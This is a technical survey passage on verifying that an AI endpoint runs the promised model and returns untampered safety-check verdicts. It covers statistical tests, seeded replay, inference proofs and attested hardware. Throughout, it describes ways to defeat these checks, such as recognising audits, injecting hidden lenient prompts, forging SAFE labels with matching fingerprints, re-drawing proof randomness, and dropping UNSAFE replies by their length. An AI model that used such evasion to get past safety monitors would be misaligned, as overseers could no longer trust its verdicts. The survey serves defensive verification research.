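An auditor who required an endpoint's replies to match a local copy's exactly would reject honest providers, even at temperature 0, where the same model should in theory always give the same reply to the same prompt. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several providers and to local copies of two models, and the providers' replies never matched the local ones exactly. Differences in hardware and software can change a token, which changes the text that the model uses to generate every later token.

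An auditor can compare the endpoint's log probabilities with those of the genuine model. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software method, because even a small change to the weights shifts the log probabilities. But they also vary between graphics processors and between versions of the serving software, and the provider decides whether to return them. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens and Anthropic returned none. A provider that recognises an audit could use the genuine model to compute them.

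Cai and colleagues conclude that only attested hardware offers a route to provable integrity. But their experiments still leave software tests useful for catching a provider that swaps in a very different model without trying to hide it.

### What newer tests answer

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct reply to the mixing experiment. It starts from the problem that honest providers use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default prompts, all of which change the text. A test that compares an endpoint with one fixed configuration may flag these differences as substitution.

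API-TAIL uses the reference model to score each reply by how surprising it is:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

$s_t$ is the surprisal of the token at position $t$, the negative logarithm of its probability. $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of that surprisal under the reference model. A changed setting shifts the scores of all the replies together, while a substitute that answers a few requests gives a few replies very high scores. API-TAIL therefore finds the temperature at which the scores average zero, which removes most of the common shift, and then counts the replies that still score above 3. It flags the endpoint if the count is higher than honest use of the model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 configurations.

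In simulated audits of 200 requests, API-TAIL wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. Mei and colleagues judged these endpoints honest from the providers' documentation and a short probe. When a closely related model answered 10% of requests, API-TAIL's power ranged from 33% to 100%, depending on the model and the length of the replies. Mei and colleagues also adapted model equality testing and the rank-based test to allow for the same range of honest configurations, and both then had zero power against 10% substitution. These adaptations come from the developers of a competing test, but the results suggest that much of the older tests' sensitivity comes from defining an honest endpoint narrowly.

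This answers only part of the objection. API-TAIL can detect when a small share of replies comes from a different model, but Cai and colleagues mixed in 8-bit copies of the same model, and API-TAIL counts 8-bit serving as honest. When replies were long, it also had almost no power to detect one copy of the model's previous release, even when that copy answered a quarter of the requests. The simulated providers chose at random which requests to answer with the substitute model and did not try to recognise the audit.

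Bruckner argues that a provider cannot recognise every fingerprint probe, because it cannot list every way of asking for a random colour. He adds that a provider able to imitate a model's answers to all of them would practically be running the model. He has not tested whether fingerprints survive rewording. Wu and colleagues cite work in which a model passed a fingerprint test after being trained to imitate the expected answers to the test's probes. A provider might not need to imitate anything, because a burst of requests for random numbers is easy to spot on an account that normally sends moderation prompts.

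### Injected prompts and false accusations

A provider that puts its own instructions before the caller's prompt changes the output even if it runs exactly the model it advertises. An auditor who sees only that output may wrongly accuse the provider of substituting another model. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to genuine copies of five models. Model equality testing then reported a different model in 67% of cases, and the rank-based test did so in 53%.

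Their own test, AgentProv, did so in 7%. The test examines which tool a model chooses instead of what it writes. The auditor offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs with different names, and asks it to schedule a meeting. The order of the tools is random and their descriptions are equally long, so the choice mainly reflects habits from training. The auditor repeats this 50 times in each of 20 situations and compares how often the model chooses each tool with how often the reference model does.

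AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs formed from 36 open models and never rejected a model compared with itself. Model equality testing did equally well on both, so AgentProv's advantage is that it tolerates added prompts. In these comparisons, one model replaced another completely, which is much easier to detect than a 10% mixture.

That tolerance is unsuitable for a safety check because verdict integrity requires the intended instructions as well as the intended model. An alarm about an injected prompt is therefore correct, even if the auditor misidentifies the cause. An endpoint could pass AgentProv with a hidden sentence in its prompt that makes the judge more lenient.

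The two kinds of test are more informative together. If an endpoint fails a text comparison but passes AgentProv, the cause is more likely to be an added prompt or a changed setting than a different model. Wang and colleagues found support for this at third-party providers, where disagreements between AgentProv and model equality testing were consistent with token counts that pointed to injected prompts. Whatever the cause, the caller should remeasure the safety check's error rates before relying on it.

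### Testing identity and testing for drift

All of these comparisons with a reference model test identity, meaning whether the endpoint behaves like the model the seller says it is. The source of the reference depends on the model and the seller.

| What the caller uses | Available reference | What a mismatch means |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model at any provider | The published weights, run on a trusted machine | The endpoint differs from the published model |
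| Closed model through a reseller or router | The developer's own API | The reseller's version differs from the developer's |
| Closed model from its developer | The same endpoint's earlier replies | The endpoint has changed since then |

In the last case, nobody outside the company has a trusted copy, so the caller cannot test identity and can only test for drift, a change from the endpoint's own past behaviour. Gao and colleagues note that model equality testing also works for this, with an earlier sample from the endpoint in place of the reference model. Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability tracking and border inputs also test for drift.

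A drift test can't show that the endpoint ever ran the right model. If the provider substituted a cheaper one before the caller took the first sample, every later sample will match. This matters less for a safety check if the caller measured its error rates on the endpoint itself rather than on another copy of the model, because the caller then mainly needs to know that the endpoint still behaves as it did then.

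The caller should therefore record the baseline on the same day as the error rates and compare every later sample with it. Comparing each sample only with the previous one could miss a series of small changes. The best inputs are the check's borderline messages, since their verdicts change first. Suppose a small update lowers the rate of "unsafe" answers on all of them from 52% to 47%. The caller needs about 2,100 verdicts from before the update and 2,100 from after it to have a 90% chance of detecting this drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the endpoint returns log probabilities, the caller can read the score directly and needs far fewer calls.

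Repeated testing also multiplies false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag an unchanged endpoint about 18 times a year. A 0.1% rate would reduce that to about once in three years, but the caller would need more calls to detect the same change. A sensible compromise is to run a small test every day and, when it raises an alarm, repeat it with a larger sample before rerunning the full set of labelled messages.

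## Checking the computation by re-running it or proving it

Outside tests measure an endpoint's behaviour over many calls, but a caller can get stronger evidence by checking the computation behind particular verdicts. If the model has open weights, anyone with a trusted copy can re-run the same input and compare the results. If the weights are secret, the provider can instead supply a mathematical proof that the promised model produced the reply. Re-running is practical today for auditors who have the weights, but proofs are still slow and need a lot of computation.

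### Why the same model gives different numbers

A trusted copy of the model with the same weights, prompt and settings will often compute slightly different numbers from the provider's. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 then rounds up to 1,010.

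A language model adds up thousands of products for each value it computes, and rounding means the order of the additions can change the result. The serving software chooses that order partly by how many requests it is processing together, which depends on other customers' traffic, so the same request can produce different logits a minute later. Different graphics processors and software versions also add in different orders. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, vary even more because other requests in the batch can affect which sub-networks a token uses.

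*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Qwen-3-235B gave 80 different replies to the same prompt over 1,000 runs at temperature 0. Serving software can prevent this variation by always adding numbers in the same order, so that rounding doesn't change between runs, but this works only while the hardware and software stay the same. An auditor with an identical machine could then demand an exact match. Most auditors can't copy the provider's machines, so they need a test that tolerates rounding differences.

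### Replaying a reply with a shared seed

At temperatures above 0, the random choice of words causes more variation than rounding does. If a model labels a message UNSAFE 97 times in 100, a reply of SAFE may be due to chance or tampering.

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, removes this ambiguity by making the random choices repeatable:

1. The caller sends a seed with the request. A seed is a number from which software generates a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers.
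2. The provider's model computes a logit $\ell_i$ for each token $i$. The software adds noise $g_i$ from the seed, multiplied by the temperature $T$, and picks the token with the highest total, $\ell_i + T g_i$. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token win with exactly the probability that the model gives it.
3. The auditor feeds the prompt and the finished reply to the trusted copy, which computes the logits for every position in one pass. The auditor regenerates the same noise from the seed.
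4. At each position, the auditor finds the token $\hat{t}$ that the trusted copy would have picked and compares it with the provider's token $t^*$.

The score for the position is the margin by which the provider's token loses:

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}).$$

The margin is 0 if the two tokens are the same, and small if they differ only because of rounding. The auditor caps very large margins to limit the effect of a few outliers, then averages the margins over many tokens and compares the result with the average from known honest runs.

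For the message that the model calls UNSAFE 97 times in 100, the logit of UNSAFE is 3.48 higher than that of SAFE. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the noise adds 1.20 more to SAFE than to UNSAFE. UNSAFE still wins by 2.28, so the honest answer is UNSAFE, and a reply of SAFE scores 2.28. Rounding is very unlikely to explain such a large margin. For the borderline message, which the model calls UNSAFE 52 times in 100, UNSAFE leads by only 0.08 before the noise. If the noise adds 0.07 more to SAFE, the lead shrinks to 0.01, and an honest provider's rounding could easily reverse it.

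Re-running the computation can expose a single altered verdict if the margin is wide. A quantized model is harder to detect because most of its tokens match the original's.

### How many tokens the test needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each model answered 2,000 chat prompts in nine configurations, producing about a million tokens per configuration. Some configurations ran the model as specified but with different GPUs or serving software. Others had a deliberate fault, such as 4-bit weights, a wrong seed or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

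With honest configurations, more than 98% of the provider's tokens matched the trusted copy's. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish 4-bit models from honest configurations almost perfectly. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's working memory of earlier tokens (the KV cache) at 8-bit precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens on the two smaller models.

The shared seed also makes cheating harder. Without one, an auditor can still measure how improbable the reply's tokens are, on average, under the trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that simpler test by adjusting a quantized model's temperature until its tokens were as improbable on average as the original's. Token-DiFR still detected the quantized model, because the seed leaves very few acceptable tokens at each position.

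The results were weaker when the auditor had to accept many kinds of honest hardware, and Token-DiFR's standard score failed to detect the temperature change on Qwen3-30B-A3B. One honest serving program differed from the others about as much as the 8-bit KV cache did, so the researchers excluded that program from their main results for that model. In a safety check, the auditor should tolerate only differences that leave the check's error rates acceptable.

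Token-DiFR needs the model's weights, the provider's sampling method and, except at temperature 0, a way to set the seed. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, already lets callers set the seed. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could behave honestly only at temperature 0 and cheat on all other requests. This wouldn't work against a safety check that sends all its requests at temperature 0, because the audited requests look like the rest.

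### Fingerprints of internal activations

A token reveals little about the computation that produced it. An auditor can learn much more from the model's activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers it computes for each token, because even a small change to the weights changes these numbers. The provider can send a compressed record of the activations with the reply, and the auditor can compare it with the trusted copy's activations.

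TOPLOC, a 2025 method that Karvonen and colleagues used for comparison, records the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer and their positions. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, according to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026). Activation-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' second method, compresses the whole list of activations $a$ into a much shorter list, the fingerprint $f = Pa$. The provider and the auditor generate the same random matrix $P$ from a shared seed, and the auditor measures the distance between the provider's fingerprint and its own. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so noticeably different activations tend to give noticeably different fingerprints.

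| Change to the model | Tokens for Token-DiFR | Tokens for Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4-bit precision | About 300 | 2 to 4 |
| KV cache at 8-bit precision | 1,000 to 5,000 | About 4 on Llama 3.1 8B, up to 20 on Qwen3-30B-A3B |

The fingerprint methods TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR both detect 4-bit weights from a few tokens, but Activation-DiFR needs less data for the same accuracy. In the hardest comparison, it needed 7.25 bytes per token, while TOPLOC needed 32.

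Fingerprints have a serious weakness for safety checks because they show that the right model processed the text, but not that it generated the text. An attacker inside the provider who wants a SAFE verdict on a harmful message can write SAFE, run the genuine model on the message followed by that word, and send the resulting fingerprint, which will match. This saves no computing time, so a provider that only wants to cut costs has no reason to do it. To catch this attack, the auditor must also check the label with Token-DiFR. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using the two methods together when confidence matters most.

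### Replaying one-word verdicts

A safety check may return only one token, while a chat reply can contain 300. To detect 4-bit weights from the tokens alone, the auditor would therefore have to pool at least 300 verdicts. The number is probably much higher, because quantization rarely changes clear verdicts, so most verdicts provide less evidence than the chat tokens in the experiments. If the provider sends activation fingerprints, a handful of verdicts may be enough.

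The hypothetical messaging service can easily pool enough tokens. Karvonen and colleagues consider 5,000 to 10,000 tokens enough for most purposes, which at one token per verdict is at most 1% of the service's million messages a day. However, the pooled result describes the whole batch, so it cannot show which verdicts the fault changed.

Replaying every verdict makes little sense. An auditor can replay a long reply several times faster than the provider wrote it, because the trusted copy reads all the tokens at once instead of producing them one by one. Replaying a one-word verdict isn't much faster than producing it, because nearly all the computation goes into reading the policy prompt and the message, which the replay has to repeat. A caller with enough machines to replay everything could use the trusted copy's verdicts and drop the endpoint.

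Replaying a random 1% of the day's traffic would also probably miss the targeted attack on 20 messages, because the sample has only about an 18% chance of including any of them. The service can improve the odds by replaying more of the verdicts that would do the most harm if false, such as a SAFE verdict that allowed an agent to delete data.

### How a proof of inference works

A caller who uses a closed model cannot re-run the computation, since only the developer has the weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider could instead prove that a particular model produced a particular reply, and the caller could check the proof without learning the weights.

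1. Before serving any requests, the provider publishes a commitment to the weights. This is a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. The provider runs the model on the caller's request and records the intermediate results.
3. The provider writes the computation as a long list of equations between the weights, the request, the intermediate results and the reply. It then produces a proof that they all hold.
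4. The caller checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the reply, which takes far less work than running the model.

The caller can save work because it doesn't check the equations one by one. Many systems use a method called sumcheck. Suppose the provider claims that the sum of $2^n$ products is $H$. It represents the products as the values of a polynomial $h$ with $n$ variables, at the points where every variable is 0 or 1. The claim is then

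$$\sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} h(x_1, \dots, x_n) = H.$$

The provider sums $h$ over all the variables except $x_1$, which leaves a polynomial $s_1$ in one variable, and sends $s_1$ to the caller. The caller checks that $s_1(0) + s_1(1) = H$ and replies with a random number $r_1$. The provider must now prove that the remaining sum, with $x_1$ fixed at $r_1$, equals $s_1(r_1)$. Each round removes one variable and halves the number of terms. After $n$ rounds, the caller only has to check one value of $h$, which it does using the commitment.

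If $H$ is wrong, the provider has to send a wrong polynomial to pass the first check. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so a random $r_1$ almost certainly exposes the difference or leaves the provider with another false claim to defend. *Sable*, a proof system by Solberg (2026) for the company MoonMath.ai, draws these random numbers from about $2^{124}$ possibilities. A sum of $2^{15}$ products, a size that occurs inside a language model, takes 15 rounds with polynomials of degree 2. The chance that a false sum passes is at most $15 \times 2 / 2^{124}$, or less than 1 in $2^{119}$.

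In practice, the provider derives each "random" number by hashing everything it has sent so far, so the caller doesn't have to answer in every round. The exchange becomes a file that anyone can check later. Random masks hide the weights. Solberg estimates that without them, a system like Sable would leak closed weights after about 20,000 proofs. A provider that proved all of the messaging service's verdicts would produce that many in about half an hour.

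### What a proof costs

In 2024, a system called zkLLM proved inference in under 15 minutes for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues give 803 seconds for a single pass through LLaMA-2-13B. At one pass per token, proving a 2,000-token reply would take over 18 days. A one-word verdict needs only one pass, but few callers can wait 13 minutes for it.

In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) called such proofs infeasible for large models. It proposed using private inference methods, which keep the caller's prompt secret from the provider, to build checks that need less computation. Later in 2026, other systems did produce proofs for large models, but these took a lot of computation.

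| System | Largest model with a proof of the whole computation | What the proof checks | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | By default, one token | 71 to 93 times the time to read the prompt |
| Sable | Qwen models with about 32 billion parameters | Every token of the reply | 41 to 50 times the time to run the model |

The two overheads are not directly comparable because Song compares FlashProve with a fast commercial-style server, while Solberg compares Sable with its own serving software.

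Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, and its default proof suits a safety check well. The proof shows that one token is the likeliest continuation of the text before it. If the verdict is a single token and the temperature is 0, this covers the whole verdict. According to Solberg, one H100 graphics processor proves about 111 tokens per second when it handles 24 windows of 1,024 tokens together. If each message and its policy prompt filled one window, the messaging service would need about 107 of these processors to prove a million verdicts a day. Each batch would take nearly four minutes, so the proofs would arrive too late to be used in deciding whether a message goes through.

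Sable does not hide the weights, so it suits open models. It would help a caller who wants certainty about an open model but lacks the hardware to run it. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, or $64,000 a day for a million such requests. Each proof is about 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

Both systems prove the computation of an integer version of the model instead of the usual floating-point one, because a proof needs exact arithmetic. The integer version can behave differently. For Qwen2.5-32B, its most likely token matched that of the 16-bit original at only 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia text. FlashProve's version differed from its original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two samples. These figures don't directly measure how often a safety verdict would change, so a caller would have to measure the safety check's error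 rates again on the integer version.

A caller also can't introduce proofs without the provider's help. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences, and all the cryptographic and hardware ones that protect against the provider need its cooperation.

### FlashProve-Next: checking random parts

Song argues that proving an integer version causes another problem. If the provider serves the ordinary model, some of its replies will differ from the integer version's, and even an honest provider can't prove those. FlashProve-Next, a preprint published in November 2026, tries to prove the computation the provider actually ran. Its sole author is an independent researcher who did not co-write FlashProve.

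The provider commits in advance to its weights, hidden prompts and method of choosing tokens. It then serves the request as usual while software records the intermediate results. After the reply, the provider commits to this record, and a hash of the commitment selects random parts to check. For each part, the proof shows that the recorded result matches a fresh calculation to within the largest error that rounding could cause. The proof also ties the reply to the caller's exact request and to a random number chosen by the caller, so a router cannot alter the message or reuse an old verdict without making the proof fail.

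By default, the proof makes 105 random checks in each of three groups: the work of reading the input, the work of producing the output, and the choice of tokens. If half of a group is wrong, all 105 checks miss the fault with probability $1/2^{105}$. A dishonest provider could keep changing a random value in its commitment until the checks missed the fault, but even with $2^{64}$ attempts, its chance of success would be about $1/2^{41}$.

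Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion parameters, is the largest model for which Song reports a full set of checks. One proof took 450 seconds on a graphics processor and 570 seconds in total, about 103 times as long as producing the reply. It used 51 checks per group and an outside random number that the provider could not predict. The proof is 8 MiB, and an ordinary processor checked it in about 11 seconds.

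Results for larger models are partial. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, the prover made only four checks of the computation and two of the tokens. If half the tokens were wrong, the two token checks would miss the fault a quarter of the time. A 1.5-second proof for Qwen3-30B-A3B covers one component, reveals the weights it uses and is not tied to the reply the caller received.

Song suggests proving a random 1% of replies to keep the amount of computation manageable. The provider would have to commit to every reply before it learned which ones to prove. Against a targeted attack, proving 1% of replies is as weak as replaying 1% of the traffic.

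### One changed label in a long reply

The default settings are designed to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, which makes nearly all of the computation wrong. But changing just one token can be enough to change a verdict. FlashProve-Next guarantees detection only if at least half of the generated tokens break the committed rule for choosing tokens, and Song explicitly excludes smaller changes to the output.

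Suppose a judge writes 200 tokens of hidden reasoning, then the label UNSAFE, then a token that ends the reply. Someone at the provider changes the label to SAFE. Now one token in 202 breaks the rule, about 0.5%, far below the 50% threshold. The 105 random checks would still include the label about 41% of the time. But in the default mode, the provider can see which tokens the hash selects before it builds the proof. If the label is among them, the provider can change a random value and draw again, which takes fewer than two attempts on average. If an outsider supplies the random number after the provider has committed, the provider can't retry, but the 51 checks in that mode include the label only about 22% of the time.

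| Reply | Tokens that break the rule | Guaranteed detection by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Label and end token | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| Label, 28-token explanation and end token | 1 of 30 | No |
| 200 reasoning tokens, label and end token | 1 of 202 | No |

The middle row resembles the SafeHarness judge, which gives its verdict first and then a short reason. The proof checks each token given the text before it. If someone changes the verdict and lets the genuine model continue from there, every later token follows the rule, even if the model justifies the wrong verdict.

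A caller can get the guarantee by asking for a label with no reasoning or explanation, though a judge that can't reason first may make more ordinary errors. Each label should also be a single token. If a forger replaces SAFE with a two-token UNSAFE, only one token in three breaks the rule.

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would cover replies of up to ten tokens, but Song estimates that the proof would take about 6.6 times as much computation. For a safety check, checking the label every time and the other tokens at random would be more efficient, but FlashProve-Next doesn't offer this. Sable doesn't have the problem because it checks every token.

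At higher temperatures, a dishonest provider could manipulate even a one-token reply. The noise that decides between SAFE and UNSAFE depends partly on a random number that the provider chooses, and Song does not claim to prevent the provider from trying several. For the message that the model calls UNSAFE 97 times in 100, the provider would need about 33 tries on average to get SAFE. It would not have to run the model again, because the noise comes in after the model has computed its logits. No token would break the rule, so the proof would pass. At a temperature of 0.1, the provider would need more than $10^{15}$ tries. However, callers can't set the temperature in version 1, so the provider would have to commit to a low one.

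Version 1 also leaves out log probabilities, so a safety check that blocks a message when the probability of "unsafe" reaches 0.5 would get no proof of that probability. Version 1 does not cover other models in the service either, such as the provider's own content filter. If that filter blocks a request before the judge runs, the provider can send a valid proof of an empty reply.

### What a correct computation leaves open

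Neither replay nor proof can show that the model judges messages accurately. If a provider commits to a weak model, every proof will verify, and every replay will reproduce the same mistakes. A model's size doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Song describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to a nominally large model whose secret weights make much of the computation trivial. The caller still has to measure error rates on labelled messages. Proofs make those measurements more useful, because the caller can request proofs during the test and later confirm that live verdicts come from the same committed model.

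Neither method detects a backdoor either, because the trusted copy or the committed model contains it too. Song puts backdoors outside the scope of verified inference and cites a related attack in which tampered weights turn harmless rounding differences into different outputs. An attacker who prepared a model this way might change a verdict just by choosing different serving software, even though the weights match the expected ones and every calculation stays within its permitted error.

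## Attested hardware

A caller who cannot wait for a proof can rely on the provider's hardware instead. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the processor isolates so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or change what runs there. The processor can sign an attestation, a statement of which software it loaded into that area. Using a TEE slows a model far less than producing a proof does and can cover every verdict, but the caller has to trust the chip maker.

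### How attestation works

IBM's *Beyond bits and bytes* describes the exchange for Intel chips on IBM's cloud. For a safety check, it would go as follows:

1. The caller sends the server a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The software in the TEE asks the hardware for a report. The report contains the measurement, a hash of the software that the hardware loaded when the TEE started.
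3. The hardware signs the measurement together with the nonce, using a key that the chip maker has certified.
4. The caller checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, confirms that the nonce is its own, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
5. If all three checks pass, the caller sends its request.

The nonce prevents the server from presenting an old attestation. The attestation must also belong to the connection that the caller is using, or an operator could obtain a genuine one from a TEE and then handle the requests on another machine. Xie and colleagues therefore have the TEE include a hash of its connection's certificate, so the signed statement is

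$$\rho = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(m,\; n,\; H(\text{cert})\big),$$

where $m$ is the measurement and $n$ the nonce.

A measurement is useful to a caller only if the caller knows which software produces it. If the provider publishes its source code and a reproducible build, anyone can compile the code, get the same program and compute the same hash. The caller, or an auditor it trusts, still has to read the code, because malicious software has a valid measurement too.

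### What an attestation must cover

The most complete list of what to attest comes from *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026). Its proposal is designed to let auditors check which model and scoring rules a public funding agency used, while keeping both secret from applicants. The TEE measures the serving software, the weights, the scoring rules and the prompt template. It then hashes the full input and the output, and signs the whole record with a key that it generated and the attestation certifies.

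A safety check needs almost the same record:

| Requirement for verdict integrity | What the evidence must cover |
|---|---|
| Right model | The weights, their precision and the serving software |
| Right instructions | The policy prompt and any text the provider adds |
| Right input | A hash of the complete input, computed inside the TEE |
| Unaltered reply | A hash of the reply, signed inside the TEE |
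| Fresh reply | The caller's nonce, and code that does not reuse stored replies |

A connection that ends inside the TEE can replace the two hashes while the caller is online, since nobody outside can change what passes through it. The signed record is still useful for later audits.

The measurement can easily omit the model's weights. If the software loads these large files after the TEE has started, the measurement covers only the program that loads them. That program then has to hash the weights and reject any that don't match the expected hash. This also works for closed models, because a hash doesn't reveal the weights. But the caller can connect the hash to a model's name only if the developer publishes the hash.

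The evidence must also cover the graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the computation. Attesting only the main processor would leave the model running on an unchecked device. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a way to attest both. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode extends the protection to the GPU. The hardware encrypts the links between the processors, and the caller receives one report from Intel's hardware and one from NVIDIA's.

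With all of this in place, an attacker at the provider could no longer change the verdicts on 20 chosen messages, an attack that replaying or proving 1% of the traffic would probably miss. The caller could also detect silent updates, because new software or weights change the measurement, but it would have to approve each update. If it accepts whatever measurement the provider announces, it is trusting the provider again. Bicakci recommends that an independent body keep the list of approved measurements.

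Attestation would catch only some serving faults. One of Anthropic's three faults in 2025 sent requests to servers with the wrong configuration, and a measurement that included the configuration could have exposed it. Another was a compiler bug, which attestation would have missed because a caller who approved the software would have approved the bug with it.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Someone who chats with a developer's agent has only the developer's word that a safety check, or guardrail, is in place. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets the developer prove that the guardrail is in place without publishing the agent (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*).

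An open-source wrapper program contains the guardrail and its settings. The TEE measures the wrapper, which then loads the developer's private agent and controls all its inputs and outputs. For each input $x$ and reply $r$, the TEE signs the measurement together with $d = \mathrm{Hash}(x, r)$. The user computes the expected measurement from the public code, hashes the input and reply, and compares both results with the signed values. In simulated attacks, these comparisons detected all 10 changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 to the attestation and all 100 to the reply.

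Jin and colleagues ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of trusted execution environment (TEE). They tested two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, and Loki, a tool that checks facts through web searches.

| Task | Without TEE | With TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Agent's reply to chat prompts | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
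| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Agent's reply to factual questions | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

The reported average overhead is 34%, although the four increases average 30%. Producing the attestation takes another 98 milliseconds, and verifying it takes 5. The added time hardly matters for a chatbot that answers in seconds, but a single Llama Guard check takes 53% longer once the attestation is included. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a typical non-TEE server that can run the agent, mainly because the whole guardrail environment has to fit in the TEE's memory.

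Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should advertise the result as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples in their test, and the attestation is still valid for the 46% it missed. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail to find harmful replies that it accepts. Their example is a financial news agent that misleads its users with a valid proof attached. If the private agent can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the developer's part to prompts that cannot execute anything.

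Their experiment has another gap that matters more for verdict integrity. The wrapper ran in the TEE, but it called Llama Guard outside the TEE through OpenRouter, a commercial router. The attestation therefore proves that the wrapper requested a verdict and handled the response as its code prescribes, but not that the response came from Llama Guard. Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust such outside services. For the attestation to cover the verdict, the guardrail model would have to run in an attested environment too.

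The signed hash, as described, also contains no challenge from the user. The developer passes messages between the user and the agent, so the developer could submit the same input repeatedly and forward only the preferred reply. A nonce would let the user detect an old reply but would not stop the developer from choosing among new ones, because the developer could submit the same nonce each time. A direct connection from the user into the TEE would prevent this.

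### A router inside a TEE

AEGIS, a router that Xie and colleagues designed in June 2026, uses such a connection so that callers don't have to trust the router's operator. Unlike signed replies, AEGIS needs no cooperation from the provider.

Only the code that handles the caller's text runs in the TEE. Logins, billing and the choice of provider account stay on the operator's ordinary server, which never receives the text. A small program running alongside the caller's software checks the attestation before sending anything. The code in the TEE then forwards the request and returns the reply, both unchanged. It can connect only to destinations listed in its measured code, so the operator cannot redirect requests to its own server.

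The code is 851 lines long, short enough to audit. To test this, Xie and colleagues planted ten security violations in a small test version and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and OpenAI's Codex found eight. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, including 2.0 from the TEE itself. Opening each session took another 12 milliseconds. In tests, AEGIS blocked all the attacks that Liu and colleagues had catalogued, including rewritten commands and stolen credentials.

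For a safety check, AEGIS guarantees that the provider received the caller's exact policy prompt and message, and that the caller received the provider's exact reply. Xie and colleagues assume that the provider is honest. An unattested provider can still quantize the model, add a hidden prompt or change a verdict, and AEGIS will deliver the result unchanged. The caller is about as well protected as with a direct connection, and keeps the convenience of a router. Xie and colleagues suggest that a later version could also require an attestation from the next server.

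The operator also keeps two ways to influence a verdict. It chooses among the approved destinations, so a caller who has tested a model at only one provider should approve only that one. It can also see the length of each encrypted reply, because AEGIS does not pad replies to equal length. UNSAFE is two letters longer than SAFE, so an operator could probably tell them apart and drop only the UNSAFE replies. If the caller's software allows messages that have no verdict, dropping an UNSAFE reply has the same effect as changing it to SAFE. Verdicts of equal length would prevent the operator from telling them apart this way.

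### The case for TEEs and their cost

Cai and colleagues found software tests unreliable. They favour TEEs because an attestation identifies the code and weights directly, so it doesn't matter how similar a substitute's answers are. They see adoption as the main obstacle, because providers need suitable hardware, a willingness to offer attestations, and serving software that outsiders can inspect.

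They also measured the slowdown by running Llama-3-8B on one NVIDIA H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. With 64 simultaneous requests, the TEE reduced the number of tokens per second by 2.9%. The delay before the first token rose by a larger percentage, from 65 to 71 milliseconds for a single request and from 68 to 79 with 64. The reply to a one-word safety check is little more than the first token, so the caller should expect the larger percentage slowdown, which is only 6 to 11 milliseconds.

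An older study of Hopper chips found that the overhead was below 7% for most queries. According to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), that study identified data transfers between the main processor and the GPU as an important source of it.

For the newer Blackwell generation, Asad and Grunseid compared the same B200 machine with and without protection. Well-configured systems lost 1% to 3% of their throughput, while standard serving software lost 30% to 40%. The standard software lost more because it sent many small instructions to the GPU for every token, and protection added about 12 microseconds to each. Bundling the instructions removed most of the loss. Both work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, but they describe their set-up in detail and report the bad results too.

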